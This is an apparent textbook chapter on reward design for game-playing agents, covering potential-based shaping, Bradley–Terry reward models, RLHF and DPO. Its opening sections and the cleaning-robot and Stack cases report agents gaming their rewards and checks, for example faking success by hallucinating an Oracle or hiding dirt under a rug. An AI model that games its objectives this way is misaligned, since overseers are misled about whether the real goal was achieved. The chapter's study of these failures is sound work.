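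In NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents hardly ever succeed, so researchers commonly train them on the game score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed whatever monsters came along, presumably because this was a safer source of points than going deeper.

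A reward for exploration can fail in the same way. The developer of an agent for Pokémon Red rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. This got the agent out of its starting room and into the first town, where it stopped beside animated water and flowers. The animations kept producing slightly different images, which counted as new screens and earned the agent more rewards.

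A reward given only for final success can have loopholes too. StarCraft agents trained without shaped rewards learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought the battle for them. In NetHack, a scripted check recorded that an agent with an additional reward from a language model had found a character called the Oracle in 40% of runs. Finding the Oracle normally requires going down several levels, but the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the check recorded a success when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this trick, so a reward that has worked with a weak agent may still fail with a stronger one.

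### Potential-based shaping

One form of reward shaping rules out endless loops by design. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state of the game a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number at or slightly below 1 that determines how much later rewards count. The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses it again by moving back.

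Suppose that in Courier γ is 1, and the town gate has a potential of 0, the market 2 and the bridge on the way to the lighthouse 5. The market also has a coin worth 1 point that reappears after every visit. The agent walks in a circle from the gate to the market, then to the bridge and back to the gate.

| Move | Potential-based reward | Coin bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to market | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 |
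| Market to bridge | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Bridge to gate | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 1 |

After 40 laps, the potential-based reward still totals zero, while the coin reward totals 40 points, four times the reward for a delivery. The potential-based total would be zero whatever numbers were chosen. Along any route, the potential of each place in between is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, which is zero when the route ends where it began.

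Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes which policy is best, whatever potential the designer picks. A bad potential can slow learning but cannot make circling the market better than delivering the parcel. If runs end, the designer also has to give all final states the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise the agent earns a bonus for being in a high-potential state when the run ends.

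A hand-written reward may need only a small change, as in the StarCraft example. If the potential is minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, ten points of damage still give a reward of 10, but the agents lose 10 when the shields grow back, so they no longer gain by waiting for them to recover. VPT's limits on quantity similarly stop the agent from being rewarded for logs forever, but they take nothing back if the agent loses what it has collected, and they lack the same guarantee.

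The guarantee also means that shaping preserves a bad goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the reward came from a sensor that could not tell a covered square from a clean one. Potential-based shaping guided the robot towards dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. The trained robot covered two squares and took no dirt to the bin.

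Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or finished an episode still carrying some. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. The penalty was not enough on its own, because a robot exploring at random finds the rug much sooner than it completes the long trip to the bin, so half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot drifted back towards its old results. The experiment used a single layout, so it provides little evidence of how well the penalty and demonstrations would work elsewhere.

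### A current case: one controller for many games

VPT's reward applied to one game, while the small browser-game controller in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (November 2026) trained on the scores of 395 games. The controller first imitated 31,626 replies from a model more than ten times its size, each containing some reasoning and a short series of key presses. The researchers kept every complete reply in the correct format, whether or not it led to good play. The controller then practised on the same games by reinforcement learning.

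The reward for a reply was the change in the game's score while its key presses were running. For each reply, training added up the rewards from that point onwards and compared the total with those from other attempts at the same game. Each decision therefore got its own weight, rather than sharing one weight with the whole episode as in the simple update formula. The researchers had first tried weighting whole episodes and saw no clear improvement.

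A score had to change often, rise with good play and depend on what the player did. It could not grow by itself, because that would have rewarded waiting. More questionably, the researchers later chose to discard every drop in score, because the program that read the score couldn't distinguish a penalty from a hidden restart. The controller therefore got no direct signal when it lost points, and in principle an agent could collect reward by repeatedly losing points and winning them back.

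On 31 tasks from games outside the training set, the original model averaged 5.08% progress towards the goals. Imitation raised this to 17.68%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.82%, practically the same as the larger model it had imitated. Imitation also increased the share of the model's replies that were valid commands from under 1% to almost 98%. Reinforcement learning barely changed that share, so its gain came from choosing better actions. More than half of that gain came from three simulation tasks, and the average on arcade games fell slightly.

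Unlike VPT, the controller was trained without a KL penalty. It may not have needed one because the scores in its training games changed often, so the controller had to retain fewer skills for long periods without a reward. Across the benchmark's full 170 tasks, the controller trained with reinforcement learning averaged 30.90%, while a larger model that wrote a game-playing program and revised it between attempts averaged 47.80%.

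### Repairing a reward that the agent exploits

Checks should start with recordings of the agent, because the problem will not show up in the reward curve. The StarCraft researchers saw rewards rising and thought training was on course until they looked at what the agents were doing. Reviewers should look most closely at the runs with the highest reward, but they should also watch a random sample and separately count how often the agent achieves the real goal.

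The next step is to find out exactly which behaviour earns the reward. Printing each part of the reward next to the video, step by step, helps. Sometimes watching is enough, as with the Pokémon agent and its flowers. In other cases the cause is how training uses the reward. The browser-game researchers had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, lead further training of their controller on Stack. In this game, the player drops moving blocks onto a tower and loses whatever hangs over the edge. Every successful drop earned at least 0.2 points, and more if a larger part of the block stayed on the tower.

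An audit of all 1,024 replies from that training run found that training had reinforced 115 drops that lost more than half of the block. Training compared each reply with seven others from the same position, so it could reinforce a bad drop if the others were worse. One of the reinforced drops kept less than 1% of the block, which made the tower almost impossible to continue.

The next step is to change the reward or the environment. The reward usually has to change if the agent is exploiting something that belongs in the game, such as regenerating shields, but it is often better to fix the environment if the agent is exploiting a bug or a gap in the software. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. The Pokémon developer only had to raise the threshold for what counted as a new screen. For Stack, the new rule gave positive reward only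 to drops that kept at least 90% of the block and came within one percentage point of a reference player's drop. It also stopped comparing replies with each other.

A practical advantage of a hand-written reward, whether a person or a language model wrote the code, is that the designer can correct a rule and test the new version on old recordings before training. For Stack, this check showed that all 115 bad drops would now count against the agent. A learned reward model has no single rule to correct, and agents exploit it in other ways.

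The last step is to retrain, preferably from the policy as it was before it learned the exploit. An agent that has long exploited the reward may rarely try the intended behaviour, which leaves the new reward with little to reinforce. The second Stack run started from the same point as the first. It no longer reinforced bad drops, but the controller still played poorly. In its training simulator, it reached an average height of 4 layers out of 30, compared with 3.75 after the first run and 3.5 before either run. Only 76 of its 1,024 practice replies were precise drops, too few for the better reward to have much effect.

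The retrained agent also needs monitoring, since it may find another loophole. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders first learned to grab a wall and run away with it across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, and the hiders found an angle at which they could push ramps through the new walls.

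## Training a reward model from preferences and fine-tuning on it

When a designer cannot write the goal as a rule, a judge can compare pairs of the agent's runs, and a network trained on those comparisons can supply the reward. Developers of language models use the same procedure. Jelley and colleagues applied it to the game Bleeding Edge and described every stage, including one that went wrong.

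Bleeding Edge is a four-against-four team game released in 2020. On the map used in the experiment, each player starts at one of four points on an island with three jump pads. The pads launch players onto different parts of the main island, so the best choice depends on where the opponents are. The researchers trained the agent once to always take the left pad and once to always take the right.

### The agent before reinforcement learning

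The agent received a small image of the game ten times a second and controlled 12 buttons and two joysticks. Its policy was a 103-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The policy took the last 32 images as input, or about three seconds of play.

In the first stage, the policy imitated 9,875 hours of human play from 8,788 matches. In 1,000 test runs, it then reached a jump pad 56% of the time, most often the middle one, which human players also favour. An agent choosing actions at random never reached one. The researchers blame many of the failures on differences between the recordings and the test. For example, the recordings contain all 13 playable characters, while the test used only Ninja.

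In the second stage, the policy imitated 300 successful human runs with Ninja, 100 for each pad, and its success rate rose to 89%. A network of the same size trained only on the 300 runs, without the large dataset, succeeded about 80% of the time. When that network missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it kept running into the wall, whereas the agent trained in both stages often turned round and tried again. None of the 300 runs showed such a recovery, so the agent had presumably learned it from the large dataset.

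### Collecting runs and comparing them

The fine-tuned agent then played 2,400 runs. The researchers used 1,000 to train the reward model and 1,400 to test it. The agent's runs suit this purpose better than human recordings because the reward model will later have to score this agent's successes and mistakes.

The runs also need to differ, since a judge learns little from two nearly identical recordings. In Bleeding Edge, the normal randomness of the policy provided enough variety, and a higher sampling temperature would have provided more. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes deliberately creating variety in a racing game by training a separate agent to drive in different styles. This yielded 118 preferences for fitting rewards for aggressive and timid driving.

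*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, traces it back to TAMER, an early system in which people repeatedly scored an agent's actions. The 2017 version that Jelley and colleagues follow uses comparisons instead, so a judge doesn't have to keep a fixed scale in mind.

In Bleeding Edge, a short program judged the runs. It ranked runs that reached the target pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none. If two runs had the same result, it ranked the shorter one higher. The program compared every pair of runs. Since n runs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the 1,000 training runs gave 499,500 preference labels, and 100 labels required only about 15 runs.

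Human judges also supply more comparisons per clip when they rank several clips at once. A judge who ranks five clips supplies ten comparisons, or two for each clip watched, while a judge who watches separate pairs supplies half a comparison per clip. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that sorts recordings of simulated robots by similarity and lets the judge compare whole groups. In the paper's expert evaluation, this produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs. Both methods may reduce accuracy, because ranking many clips takes more concentration and a judge comparing groups may not look closely at every recording.

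### The Bradley–Terry model

A label records which of two runs won, but the reward model has to output a number for each run. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It gives each run a strength of e^r, where r is the run's score, and assumes that the judge picks run A with a probability equal to A's share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

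Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the loss that training reduces:

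L = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose a reward model for Courier gives run A a return of 2.0 and run B a return of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts that the judge will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. If the judge prefers A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the judge prefers B, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Some projects also let the judge declare a tie, which counts as half a label for each run.

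| Judge's label | Loss | Effect on the gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.20 | Widens it, with strength 0.18 |
| Tie | 0.95 | Narrows it, with strength 0.32 |
| B is better | 1.70 | Narrows it, with strength 0.82 |

The strength in the last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how far one training step moves the scores. A label that contradicts the model's prediction moves them more than four times as far as one that confirms it. This helps the model correct its errors, but it also makes a judge's wrong key press on an obvious pair more damaging than hesitation over a close one.

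The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that in the 2017 method, a run's score r is the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps, so the trained network can also reward individual steps. Jelley and colleagues' network scores the run as a whole. Both methods give each run a single number, which, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, limits them to preferences without cycles. They therefore can't represent the circular majorities that three designers' tastes in walking styles can produce.

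### Fixing the scale of the reward

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. The size of the gaps depends on how much the labels disagree. If judges prefer A to B in 82% of repeated comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.5, because a wider gap would add more loss on the other 18% than it removed on the 82%. If they prefer A every time, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Widening it from 1.5 to 3 reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, and a gap of 15 reduces it to less than a millionth.

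Labels from a consistent rule never disagree, so nothing in the loss stops the scores of the best and worst runs from drifting apart. Jelley and colleagues ran into this problem and added L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights. After training, they also rescaled the output:

r′ = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores among the training runs. If these are −3 and 5 in Courier, run A's return changes from 2.0 to about 0.63 and run B's from 0.5 to about 0.44. Rescaling keeps the runs in the same order, so it doesn't change how many comparisons the model gets right.

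Jelley and colleagues call the rescaling crucial and often overlooked. It matters because their policy update multiplies by the reward itself, without subtracting the batch average b. If the raw scores all lay between 100 and 108, an update without rescaling would raise the probability of the actions in every run, good or bad, with a weight of at least 100. The effect of the part shared by all runs would cancel out over very many runs, but in a batch of 16 it would outweigh the differences that the agent needs to learn from.

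Subtracting b would remove that problem but not the effect of the scale. Multiplying the scores by ten makes every update ten times as large, as multiplying the step size by ten would. If training includes a KL penalty, it also weakens the penalty as much as dividing β by ten would. So a value of β that worked with one reward model may be useless with the next unless the designer rescales both models' scores.

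The rescaled reward can still fall outside the range from 0 to 1 during reinforcement learning, because the limits come from the reward model's training runs. The model rates a run that scores 1.5 above every run the judge compared. The designer should watch runs like this before trusting their scores.

### Building the reward model on the agent

A run of 100 images contains almost five million numbers. A network that starts with random weights would have to learn from a few hundred labels what a jump pad looks like, how the character moves and which pad the judge wants. The agent's network has already learned much of this by predicting what players do.

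The researchers passed each run through the fine-tuned policy and took the 1,024 numbers its transformer produced at each step, just before the part that chooses the buttons. A small network reduced these to three numbers per step, and another small network combined the three numbers from all 100 steps into a single score. Training changed only these two networks. For comparison, the researchers trained reward models that received a random mixture of each image's pixels instead of the transformer's numbers.

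The model that used the agent's features exceeded 90% accuracy after about 100 comparisons and reached about 100% with 500,000. The versions with random mixtures were erratic. For the right pad, their accuracy fell with more labels to about 20%, far below chance. The researchers suspect that these models had found a misleading pattern. Of the agent's successful runs to the right pad, 84% began at the same starting point, so the models may have learned to score short runs from that point highly, whichever pad they reached.

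Roughly 30% of the agent's runs reached the target pad, 60% reached another pad and 10% reached none. In about 46% of pairs, then, both runs had the same kind of result and only their length decided the label. A model that always recognised the result but guessed about length would be right about 77% of the time. The reward model was right 90% of the time, so it must also have learned something about length. This was probably easy, because the researchers padded short runs with black images. A designer who cares mainly about the pad should measure accuracy separately on pairs with different results.

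Reusing the agent's network also has a drawback. If the policy's features do not distinguish a flower bed from a lawn, a reward model built on them cannot learn to penalise trampled flowers, no matter how many labels the designer collects.

### Reinforcement learning on the learned reward

In the final RL stage, the agent played 9,600 episodes, about a day of play because the game runs in real time. The reward model scored each episode as a whole, and that score was the return. The policy was updated after every 16 episodes, for a total of 600 updates. The reward model stayed frozen throughout this stage.

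Jelley and colleagues used REINFORCE instead of PPO, a more elaborate algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each episode had only one reward, given at the end, so they saw little benefit in estimating which steps had earned it. They also found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they trained only the part of the policy after the transformer, leaving most of the network unchanged.

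The procedure worked for the left pad with every reward model, including the one fitted to about 100 comparisons. More accurate reward models generally produced better agents, but most agents needed nearly all of the 600 updates to reach the left pad consistently.

### Why the right pad was harder

After the same amount of training, the agent reached the right pad in only about 40% of episodes, although that pad looked equally easy to reach. The researchers found the reason by plotting the runs from before reinforcement learning. Runs to the left pad had begun fairly evenly at all four starting points, but only 1% of runs to the right pad had begun at the two points on the right-hand side.

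Half of all episodes start at those two points, where reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. An agent that mastered only the other two starting points would succeed in at most half of its episodes, which is consistent with the 40% success rate.

To check this explanation, the researchers trained the agent from before the second stage, whose runs were more varied, on the same reward models. It learned the left and right pads at more similar rates, but learned more slowly and succeeded less often in the end. The second stage had made the agent more reliable but had also removed some of the variety that reinforcement learning needed. Balancing the demonstrations by pad had not prevented this, so a designer should also check how often the agent succeeds from each starting point.

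To fix this, Jelley and colleagues added a step before reinforcement learning that they call *preference fine-tuning*. They scored the 1,000 training runs with the reward model and trained the policy to imitate the top 20%. This needed no new runs or labels. With the most accurate reward model, the agent then learned to reach the right-hand pad almost every time within the same 9,600 episodes. The extra step also sped up training for the left-hand pad.

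The step's benefit on the right-hand side is harder to explain, because only 1% of successful runs started there, so very few of the 200 selected runs can have. Most likely, imitating the selected runs taught the agent to head for the right pad in general, and it did this from other starting points often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Preference fine-tuning also depends on the reward model ranking the top runs correctly. If the model had given high scores to short runs from one particular starting point, the agent would have imitated the wrong runs.

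### When a rule replaces the judge

The experiment's main limitation is that a program, not a person, judged the runs. The researchers could have turned the program's rule into an external reward, for example 1 point for the target pad minus a small amount for each second. That reward would have had no labelling errors and needed no rescaling. It would not have solved the problem with the right pad, which came from a lack of successful runs.

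The researchers did not train an agent directly on a hand-written reward, so the experiment cannot show how much was lost by using a learned model instead. They used a simple rule to stand in for preferences that are hard to write down, which let them vary the number of labels without paying anyone. Their results are good evidence that an agent can learn from a reward model's scores, but they don't show that people's judgments would be consistent enough to fit one.

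People may also disagree with a rule systematically. In a robotics experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips while the screen showed each clip's return. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because movements that score well can look clumsy or indirect.

The source of the labels can change the reward model even when the recordings stay the same. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) tested this in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, by training two models on the same 3,592 pairs, one with labels from game outcomes and the other with labels from the language model GPT-5.6-sol. The model trained on outcomes was right on 86% of ordinary new pairs and 61% of a harder set of "trap" pairs, compared with 76% and 39% for the other model. The test counted the game's outcome as the right answer, which favours a model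 trained on outcomes. That is fair if the designer wants an agent that wins, but it would be the wrong test if they want a particular style of play.

### Game agents trained on people's judgments

DeepMind researchers had already tried the full sequence in a simulated playroom, with human judges. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that first learned by imitating people carrying out each other's instructions. Raters then annotated videos of the agent working with people, and a reward model trained on their annotations guided reinforcement learning. The final agent succeeded more often than the imitation-trained one and reached 92% of the human success rate.

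More recent work with human labels often departs from that sequence. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who had watched agents learn three visual games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person adjusted a rating between −1 and 1 while the agent played, for five minutes in bowling and ten in each of the other games. The agents had no earlier training by imitation.

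These ratings are hard to use directly. Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical clips from different times in a session. They suspect that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. Lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. Either way, ratings given a few seconds apart should be easier to compare, so the researchers took ten consecutive clips at a time, covering about five seconds, and compared the ratings in pairs to get 45 preference labels. If two ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale, they counted the pair as a tie. Agents did worse when the researchers removed either the short window or the ties.

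Ji and Chen fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's labels and let the agents continue training without further feedback. For the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores, these models worked better than a model that predicted the ratings directly. Across all 50 people, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt because some people's feedback was poor.

The researchers then had all 50 models vote on each pair of clips and trained new reward models on the share of votes. If 35 of the 50 favoured clip A, the label would be 0.7 rather than 1. Agents trained with the new reward models did best in all three games. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, they also beat agents with a hand-written reward for distance and exploration. Pooling everyone's original labels into one training set worked less well in those two games, probably because people had labelled similar clips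 in conflicting ways. The result supports averaging over many judges when they share a goal, though averaging would lose one person's taste if a designer wanted to capture it.

Another approach skips the reward model. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each run's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. Turning that formula round gives the reward that a policy would be best for:

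R(τ) = β · log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) + constant

The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one run's reward from the other's. The resulting loss contains only the policy's own probabilities, so training can raise the probability of preferred runs directly. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It has no separate reward model to score the new runs that the agent produces later, so further training needs new labels.

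In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to Minecraft agents that receive their instructions as a list of numbers. They left the network unchanged and adjusted only the list, which had 512 entries for one agent. Across 17 tasks, that agent's results improved by 72% on average. Much of this average comes from a few tasks with very low starting points, such as one where success rose from 1.2% to 7.4%.

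Most of those labels came from the game's own rewards. People labelled runs for only one task, climbing a hill, where the cost of labelling limited the researchers to 40 good and 40 bad runs. The agent's skill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 on each figure, so the improvement may be due to chance.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) used human preferences to revise a written scoring rubric, so the researchers did not need to fit a new reward model to them. The agent follows conversational instructions in many 3D games, and the language model Gemini scores videos of its attempts from 0 to 100 according to the rubric. The researchers collected human preferences on a small set of runs and adjusted the rubric until Gemini's scores agreed with them.

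## Scripted and learned rewards compared on the same agent

DeepMind's playroom experiment is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward on a game agent. The researchers started with an agent trained by imitation, then trained one version further with a reward model fitted to people's judgments and another with scripts that checked whether it had completed a task. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the two versions on scripted tests and on requests that people had made.

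### The Playhouse and its labels

The Playhouse is a simulated house with several rooms and hundreds of objects, arranged differently each time. Two players share it for five minutes. One, the setter, types instructions or questions, and the other, the solver, carries out the instructions or answers the questions. The agent first learned by imitating recordings of people playing both roles. People then acted as setters for the agent. In some of these sessions, a second person took over the controls whenever the agent failed and handed them back afterwards.

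Two such sessions may have different rooms, requests and conversations, so it is hard to say which went better. The researchers therefore asked raters to compare moments within one session. A rater watched the recording from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regress. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, the rater would mark progress when the solver picked up the duck and again when it entered the bedroom, and regress if it picked up the wrong object or knocked things over.

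Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. Most sessions had only one rater.

### From marks to a reward

The reward model takes in everything the solver has seen and read up to step t, written x_t, and outputs a single number, the utility U(x_t). Training picks an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ from the same session and looks at the marks between them. It treats those marks as a preference for one of the two moments and applies the Bradley–Terry formula:

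| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁)) | Raises the later utility above the earlier one |
| Only negative | −log σ(U(x_t₁) − U(x_t₂)) | Lowers the later utility below the earlier one |
| None | C · (U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁))² | Keeps the two close together |
| Both kinds | Pair skipped | None |

Training skips mixed pairs because the marks don't record whether the progress outweighed the mistake. The constant C sets how strongly the loss penalizes drift in the utility when nothing notable happens.

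The researchers also made artificial failures from about a third of the sessions by swapping in an instruction from another session or replacing what the solver had said. A network that ignored the instruction would score these incorrectly. They also tried another reward model that predicted the raters' marks directly. Training with it improved on imitation but produced a significantly worse agent than training on utilities.

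During reinforcement learning, the agent receives the change in utility at each step:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

Suppose the agent fetching the duck drops it once on the way:

| Event | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | |
| Picks up the duck | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Drops it | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Picks it up again | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Puts it on the shelf | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | | 2.5 |

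The total equals the final utility minus the initial one. As in potential-based shaping, everything in between cancels:

[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] + [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] + … + [U(x_T) − U(x_{T−1})] = U(x_T) − U(x₀)

### What this reward prevents

An agent cannot keep collecting a reward for changes in utility by staying in a promising situation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The reward model gave points for being in situations that usually lead to success, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A reward for changes in utility would have given the agent points only once, when it reached the rung.

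Summing the changes in utility does not correct errors in the utility itself, so an agent can still gain reward by ending the session in a situation the model overrates. Potential-based shaping is added to a reward that already expresses the goal, but in the Playhouse the changes in utility were the whole learned reward.

Loops are not completely ruled out either. The reward model has a memory, so its utility depends on the whole session and may not return to its old value when the duck returns to the floor. The model needs this memory because a second completed request should count as further progress. But if lifting the same duck again also counted as progress, the agent could gain reward by lifting it repeatedly.

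The sum also ignores discounting. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.96, so a reward 25 steps away counts for about 36% of its value. An action that gains 1 point of utility now and loses 2 points 25 steps later lowers the final utility by 1, but training would encourage it because its discounted value is 1 − 0.72, or +0.28.

The researchers were also concerned that an agent might avoid an action that raters usually mark as a mistake, even when a longer task requires it. This could happen because raters find it easiest to judge what has just happened, and the loss weights every mark equally.

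### How the agents were tested

The researchers gave the agent realistic requests to practise on by recreating the start of a recorded session and replaying the human setter's actions and messages while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes. The agent also continued to train on human recordings, and the researchers needed a KL penalty only for the part of the policy that decides when to speak.

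There were three tests:

- **Scripted tasks.** In six kinds of task, a program generated the request and checked the result. The agent had to go somewhere, lift an object, put one object next to another, name a colour, count objects or say whether an object existed.
- **Recorded scenarios.** The researchers took 162 situations from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. The requests included forming a triangle from books and touching a plant with a toy bird. Each agent continued each scenario ten times, and people judged whether it had succeeded.
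- **Live play.** People gave an agent an average of 3.5 instructions in five minutes and judged each one.

The agent with the learned reward beat the imitation-trained agent on all three evaluations. In live play it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with an implied rate of about 96% for people in the same role. It also did better on all six scripted tasks, although it had never received their rewards. On the task of placing one object next to another, further imitation training no longer helped, but reinforcement learning on the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. On the scripted tasks and the recorded scenarios, the agent with the learned reward also beat an imitation-trained agent with more than twice as many parameters.

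The agent with the scripted reward did well on the six scripted tasks it trained on but scored poorly on the 162 recorded scenarios. The researchers take this as a sign that scripted rewards are limited when the aim is natural interaction with people.

### Was the script to blame?

The result is weaker evidence against scripted rewards than it appears, because the two agents also practised different requests. The agent with the scripted reward practised six kinds of task, with requests in a program's fixed wording, while the other practised thousands of requests that people had made up and typed. An agent that spends its final RL stage on six kinds of task may do badly on towers and triangles whatever the source of its reward.

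| | Practised on six scripted tasks | Practised on people's requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripted reward** | Did well on the six tasks, poorly on the scenarios | Missing |
| **Learned reward** | Missing | Did well on all three tests |

A clean comparison would fill in the missing cells and give every agent the same starting policy, training algorithm and amount of practice. Agents in the same column would also get the same requests and starting situations. The bottom-left cell is the easier one to fill. If an agent that practised only the six tasks with the learned reward also failed the scenarios, narrow practice would be the likely cause. If it passed them, the scripted rewards would be the more likely cause of the other agent's failure. People who had not labelled the training data should judge the results, so that the learned reward doesn't benefit from matching particular raters' habits.

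Some of the 162 requests closely resemble the six scripted tasks, such as lifting a boat or counting bananas. Separate scores for these would help too. If the agent with the scripted reward did well on them and failed only on unfamiliar kinds of request, that would point to narrow practice.

The top-right cell is harder to fill because someone has to script a check for every request. This is a drawback of scripted rewards, but it isn't evidence of how well an agent would learn from such checks.

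DeepMind has since trained an agent, *SIMA 2*, on a broad set of scripted checks. This was its final RL stage, run in several 3D games and the Playhouse before the experiments that used a language model as the judge. People explored random game states and suggested tasks that a player could complete from there. The researchers paired each task with a program that verified success, found more tasks by running such programs on human recordings, and removed tasks that people couldn't finish in time. Human raters then judged the agent on other tasks, including some that would have been hard to check with a program. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players.

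This suggests that an agent trained on scripted rewards can still satisfy human judges if the tasks are varied enough. It is not proof, because SIMA 2, unlike its predecessor, was also built on the language model Gemini, and the researchers did not train a version of it on a learned reward for the same tasks.

### Building towers in two rounds

The Playhouse researchers also tested whether new labels would improve the agent further. They chose one kind of request, building a tower, and collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation-trained agent. Raters marked these sessions, and the researchers fitted a reward model and trained a first agent on it. They then collected and labelled another 66,000 sessions with the first agent, fitted a new reward model to the old and new sessions together, and trained a second agent. Both agents started from the same imitation-trained policy.

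DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates:

| Player | Towers built successfully |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained agent | 28% |
| Agent after round 1 | 57% |
| Agent after round 2 | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The gain in the second round must have come from the reward model, since both agents began with the same policy. The second reward model had more than twice as many labelled sessions as the first, and its training data included a better agent's attempts. Either difference could explain the improvement. Another 66,000 sessions with the original agent would have separated the two effects.

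### Atari games with and without the score

The two agents in the Playhouse practised different tasks, but an earlier experiment changed only the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on seven Atari games, using either the game's own score or a learned reward. The agents trained with the learned reward never received the score, and the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that displayed it.

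Contractors provided the labels after playing the game for five minutes. They compared pairs of clips lasting less than two seconds and usually answered within five seconds. Each game needed 5,500 labels, or about five hours of work. At the US minimum wage, this work cost around $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

The researchers also trained reward models on labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. These models contain no information beyond the score, so any loss of performance comes from replacing the exact score with a network's estimate. Comparing results from the program's labels and the contractors' labels then shows the effect of human judgment.

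| Game | Learned reward compared with the game score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | The program's labels matched the score or came close, with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | The program's labels came close in the end, but the agent learned more slowly |
| Q*bert | The program's labels came close but slowly; with human labels, the agent never passed the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The agent improved a lot but never caught up |
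| Enduro | Human labels beat the score |

The score was the better reward in most of these games, unsurprisingly, since the researchers also measured success by the score. Human labels were usually about as good as the program's or slightly worse. In many games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer of the program's labels. The researchers suspect that the agent did badly at Q*bert because short clips of the game are confusing.

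In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking. An untrained agent hardly ever overtakes, so it can learn little from the score. The contractors favoured clips in which the agent got closer to passing a car, so their labels worked as reward shaping. The agent trained on these labels did only about as well as DQN, a different learning algorithm, had done with the score. The score was therefore enough to learn Enduro from, but not with the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used.

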